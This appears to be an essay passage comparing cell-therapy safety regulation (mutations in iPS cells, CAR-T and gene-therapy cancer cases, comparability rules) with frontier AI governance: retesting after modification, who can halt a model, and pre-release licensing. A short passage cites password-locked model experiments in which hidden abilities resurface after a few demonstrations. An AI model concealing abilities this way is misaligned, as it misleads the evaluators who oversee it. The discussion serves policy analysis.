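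In March 2015 the team found six genetic changes in the iPS cells for a second patient, according to *Progress of stem/progenitor cell-based therapy for retinal degeneration*. Three were copy-number changes and three affected single letters of DNA. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The evolution of iPSC-based cell therapy across autologous and allogeneic pathways*, add that the copy-number changes had not shown up in the patient's original cells and that some affected a known oncogene, a gene that can help cause cancer when altered. Later analysis suggested the risk was low. But in 2015 nobody had a validated way to decide from such a finding whether to use the cells, and the team did not go ahead with the transplant.

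Accounts differ on why the trial halted. Benvenisty, Draper and colleagues (2025), in *A call to action for deciphering genetic variants*, write that the discovery of the mutations halted it. Masayo Takahashi, who led the trial, wrote in comments below Knoepfler's *Landmark IPSC clinical study on hold due to genomic issue* (2015) that the team had considered the mutations but halted mainly because of a regulatory change. She added that the mutated genes were not ones that drive tumours and that the protocol did not require a halt.

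Takahashi did not explain the regulatory change there, but a new Japanese law on the safety of regenerative medicine took effect in November 2014, after the first transplant. Her account is first-hand, though she was also trying to correct a headline about a "cancer scare". Both explanations could be partly true, because new rules may have made it harder to proceed with a mutation that nobody could interpret.

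There was a reasonable case for going ahead. Takahashi argued that genetic changes do not affect RPE cells much, and that people should judge a mutation by the type of cell, the disease and the patient's situation, not by the gene alone. But the first patient's sight had not improved, so the second would have taken an unknown risk for an uncertain benefit. In the same discussion, Jeanne Loring, another stem cell researcher, said she hoped the team had set its stopping criteria in advance, but she did not know who would have set them.

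The team eventually switched to banked cells from donors whose immune markers matched the patients'. *HLA-Matched Allogeneic iPS Cells-Derived RPE Transplantation for Macular Degeneration* reports that it treated five patients this way, the first on March 28, 2017. According to Wang, Zhang and colleagues, the switch cut preparation time from about a year to a month, and the cost per patient from nearly 100 million yen to under 20 million. Scientists still have to interpret any mutations they find, but they can do it once for a whole cell bank and have more time to investigate.

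### How to treat an unexplained warning sign

Mutations like these are common. *Perspectives from the 2025 ISCBI/ISCI joint workshop on genetic stability* (Kim, Kurtz and colleagues, 2026) describes a study of more than 2,000 samples from 146 pluripotent cell lines and the cells grown from them. About 22% of the samples had cancer-related mutations, most often in TP53, a gene that normally stops damaged cells from dividing. Suppose 22% of new cell lines had such a mutation, and a developer rejected every line that did. If it made one line for each of ten patients, the chance that all ten were usable would be only 8%.

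Ignoring the mutations could also be a mistake. Benvenisty and colleagues note that the cells given to the diabetes patient who developed a teratoma turned out to have mutations in cancer-related genes. But they also describe a trial of iPS-derived corneal cells that lacked part of the EP300 gene, and no adverse events have been linked to that mutation so far. Neither case shows how dangerous such mutations usually are.

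Benvenisty and colleagues point out that throwing away the affected cells assumes we know which mutations are harmful. The databases that developers consult also change. A gene with no known link to cancer may gain one in a later version, so a product could pass one year and fail the next without any change in its cells.

Participants in the June 2025 workshop in Hong Kong concluded that the significance of these mutations for patients' safety "is yet to be established", but agreed that laboratories should monitor for them. Kim and colleagues report that the FDA's 2024 draft guidance recommends reading the whole genome at least 50 times and reporting all cancer-associated mutations.

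Even that can miss a rare mutation. Suppose 1% of the cells in a bank have a mutation in one of their two copies of a gene. Only 0.5% of the copies carry it, so there is a 78% chance (0.995^50) that none of the 50 readings will show it. One speaker at the workshop therefore recommended growing the banked cells for longer as a stress test. If the mutation helped its cells outgrow the others until they made up 20% of the culture, about five of the 50 readings would show it.

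Benvenisty and colleagues propose shared registries that would link mutations to what later happened to patients. They also want laboratory tests that measure the effects of thousands of mutations at once, and limits that depend on the type of cell and where it will go.

AI developers could keep a similar registry, though this is an inference from the cell therapy proposals. A developer might find that a model completes one difficult step of an attack but fails the rest, and not know what that implies. The registry would record the finding, the decision and any harm that followed, so that the next developer with a similar finding could learn from it. Until such a registry exists, a developer can at least decide in advance who will judge an unexpected finding and whether the release waits while they do. Otherwise people may make that decision just before a launch, when a delay is most disruptive.

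### When a treatment has already caused cancer

A regulator that learns of late cancers also has to consider what patients would do without the treatment. The FDA left CAR-T products on sale because it judged that their benefits still outweighed the risk. In January 2024 it told manufacturers to disclose the risk of T-cell cancers in a boxed warning, the most prominent kind on a US drug label. In June 2025 it dropped some other special safety requirements for CAR-T but kept the warning.

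Skysona had carried a boxed warning since its approval in 2022. In August 2025 the FDA responded to the much higher cancer rate after treatment by limiting it to boys who have no suitable matched donor for a stem cell transplant. The cancer risk was no longer worth taking when a boy had a donor, but boys without one might have no other way to stop the disease.

Sometimes the response covers related products too. In January 2003, after a second child in a French gene therapy trial developed a leukaemia-like illness, the FDA suspended 27 US trials that used similar viruses in blood stem cells. In February 2021, Bluebird Bio stopped selling Zynteglo, its treatment for an inherited blood disorder, because a patient in a trial of its sickle cell therapy, which used the same virus to deliver the gene, had developed leukaemia. Investigators found the virus's DNA in the leukaemia cells, but in a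 gene with no known role in that cancer. The FDA lifted its hold on the company's trials that June.

An AI developer could likewise restrict every model built from the same base model when one of them is found to have a dangerous ability. The Zynteglo case suggests treating the restriction as a temporary precaution, since the base model may not be the cause.

### When a changed product needs new tests

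Manufacturers often change how they make a product after testing it. *Comparability* is the question of whether the old test results still apply. Under ICH Q5E, an international guideline from 2004, the old and new versions must be highly similar, though not necessarily identical, and the manufacturer must know enough to predict that the remaining differences won't make the product less safe or effective. If laboratory tests can't settle this, the manufacturer may need new studies in animals or people.

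Some changes go further and create a new product. Takahashi's team had to apply again when it switched to donor cells, even though it was still making the same type of retinal cell for the same disease.

Small changes in cell culture can also matter. Laboratories used to grow pluripotent cells on a layer of mouse cells, but clinical manufacturers now mostly avoid this because regulators want a well-defined process without animal material. *The translational journey of human pluripotent stem cells* (Thamodaran, K and colleagues, 2026) reports that cultures without this layer more often contain cells with an extra copy of part of chromosome 1, which helps damaged cells survive. A change that removes one hazard can therefore increase another. To limit such surprises, Kawamata and colleagues advise making the cells for tumour tests by a process as close as possible to the one planned for patients.

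An AI developer faces the comparability question whenever it updates a model. California's SB 53 requires a new public report when a developer releases a "substantially modified" version of a frontier model. Under European Commission guidance, a company that modifies someone else's model generally takes on the duties of a model provider if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power that went into training the original.

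That figure may be a sensible way to assign legal duties, but it would be a poor guide to when a model needs new safety tests. In the experiments with password-locked models, a few demonstrations were often enough to bring back a hidden ability, and training on them takes a tiny fraction of the original computing power. Giving a model a new tool requires no training at all. The decision to retest should depend mainly on whether the change could affect a dangerous ability or a safeguard.

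Cell manufacturers run the same tests on the old and new versions of a product, and AI evaluators could do this with models. If a new model scores higher than its predecessor did last year, the improvement may come from better software around the model or a larger token budget. Running both models in the new setup would separate these effects from differences between the models themselves.

### Who can stop an AI model

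Before release, the developer usually makes the decision. Stelling and colleagues found that most company frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" for important steps like pausing development, and that it is unclear who has the final say or a veto. Several frameworks measure a model's risk against what competitors have released, so standards could fall across the industry. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero for involving internal auditors. Anthropic had the highest overall score, 34%, and the median was 18%.

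The state laws mostly make developers publish their plans and report problems. California can fine a company up to $1 million for breaking its own framework, but Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation is legally unclear. If a framework commits a company only to "consider" a pause, the company can probably comply without pausing. New York's law also relies on published frameworks and incident reports. Illinois will add annual independent audits from 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026).

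The EU has stronger powers. Under Article 93 of the AI Act, the European Commission can ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. If the provider refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers took effect in August 2026. As with an FDA hold, officials can first try to reach an agreement with the company. But developers don't need the Commission's permission to release a general-purpose model, so the Commission is most likely to use these powers after release.

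| | Who can stop a model or trial | What they need to show |
|---|---|---|
| FDA clinical hold | The agency | An unreasonable risk, or too little information to assess it |
| Company frameworks | The company | Whatever its own policy requires |
| California and New York laws | The company, though the state can fine it | No power to block a release |
| EU AI Act | The European Commission | That the step is necessary and appropriate |
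| US draft bill, October 2026 | The government, through a court | An imminent catastrophic risk |

The draft bill in the last row became public on October 16, when Politico published a confidential text that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The Next Web described it in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (October 2026). Safety advocates considered it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. The draft would override some state laws. Anthropic called the wording of that provision "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

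The draft differs from the FDA's rules mainly in who has the burden of proof. A drug company can't start a trial until it has given the FDA enough information to assess the risk, whereas under the draft the government would have to prove to a court that a catastrophe was imminent. Neither the cysts in Geron's rats nor the mutations in the second patient's cells would have come close to meeting a comparable standard. Test results from an AI model that nobody could explain would probably not meet it either.

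US law has a similar standard for drugs already on sale. The health secretary can immediately suspend a drug's approval if the drug poses an "imminent hazard" to public health, as happened in 1977 with the diabetes drug phenformin. But the FDA reviews the evidence for such a drug before anyone can sell it. The draft would set a similarly high bar for a model that had never gone through an approval process.

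One reason to involve a court is that an order against a widely used model could disrupt millions of users and businesses, whereas a hold on Geron's trial delayed treatment for at most ten people. Another is that a government might misuse such an order against a company it disliked. A court could guard against this without requiring proof of an imminent catastrophe, for example by reviewing a short hold soon after an agency imposed it.

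Other federal measures are voluntary or undecided. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, December 2026) reports that six companies had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued five developers to block further work on the most advanced models, according to *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (Claims Journal, November 2026).

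### Anthropic declares a threshold met

In an amended securities filing on November 10, 2026, Anthropic said it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, which covers an expected or observed doubling of the usual pace. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

Five days earlier, the evaluation group METR had published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, using the company's internal data. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. In a separate review, METR said that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration.

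METR's estimate looks a lot like an observed doubling, but it may not be the doubling that Anthropic's policy describes. METR looked at performance on tasks, while the policy combines computing power and efficiency. Outsiders can't easily settle the question because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up.

Acting on an expectation is normal in medicine. The FDA can hold a trial because patients "would be" exposed to a risk, and it stopped Geron's trial before it had any patients. If an AI capability could grow quickly, waiting for proof could mean acting too late. But the FDA also has to tell the sponsor what would resolve the hold. A company that declares a threshold met based on a forecast should likewise say which later results would show the forecast was wrong, and who would check them.

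The declaration does not appear to have led to a pause. Anthropic introduced two new models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, the same month. Anthropic is one of the six companies that agreed to hire outside auditors, but that agreement carries out an accord they signed in September, so it was not a response to the declaration.

### Whether AI models should need approval

Some people want to go beyond a power to stop models and require approval before release, as for medicines. In May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Senate committee that a new agency should license the most capable models and be able to revoke their licences. *Safe before sale* (2023), by Merlin Stein and Connor Dunlop of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, argued in detail that developers should have to prove to a regulator that their models are safe. They would have to do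 so at several points before and after release. In September 2025 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill that would bar developers from deploying the most advanced systems unless they took part in a federal testing programme.

Cost and speed are the most common objections. Developing a drug often takes a decade, but a model may be obsolete within a year. By May 2025 Altman had changed his mind, telling senators that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous" for America's lead in AI. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* (2023) that licences would concentrate the industry in fewer companies, and that falling costs would make them hard to enforce.

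Supporters can reply that some medical decisions are quick. The FDA has 30 days to object to a new trial, and the trial can start if it doesn't. A similar review of a limited first release would delay a model by a month. That would still matter in a field where open models trail closed ones by only a few months. A rule that covered only the models that cost the most to train would spare small companies, but it would cover fewer dangerous models as training became cheaper.

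A general model also has no defined use. The FDA approves a drug for a particular disease, after weighing its benefits and risks for patients who have that disease. Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI safety is not a model property* (2024) that the harm a model can do depends on its context, so nobody can judge its safety by testing the model alone. The results with different harnesses support part of this argument. But a regulator would not have to approve every use. It could test for a short list of severe hazards, much as the FDA can put an early trial on hold over safety concerns before anyone knows whether the treatment works.

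Weak measurement is the hardest problem. In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), Daniel Carpenter, a historian of the FDA, and Carson Ezell argue that the FDA's model of drug regulation fits AI poorly in several ways, including that the product is hard to define and the harms are deeply uncertain. A drug regulator can ask for a trial that measures a known outcome, but AI evaluators can't yet rule out many dangerous abilities. A regulator that demanded proof of safety might have to reject every advanced model, while one that accepted today's tests as proof could give people false confidence. Carpenter and Ezell think better tests and experience with other kinds of AI regulation could together overcome some of these problems.

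But uncertainty is also a reason not to let the company that wants to sell the model decide alone. Cell therapy regulators can't interpret most mutations either, but they have let trials begin with a few patients at a time and years of follow-up. An AI regulator could permit a limited release on similar terms without certifying that the model is safe. That would not work for open weights, which nobody can recall. The case for requiring approval in advance is therefore strongest for the most capable open models, even though it would reduce the openness that makes them useful.
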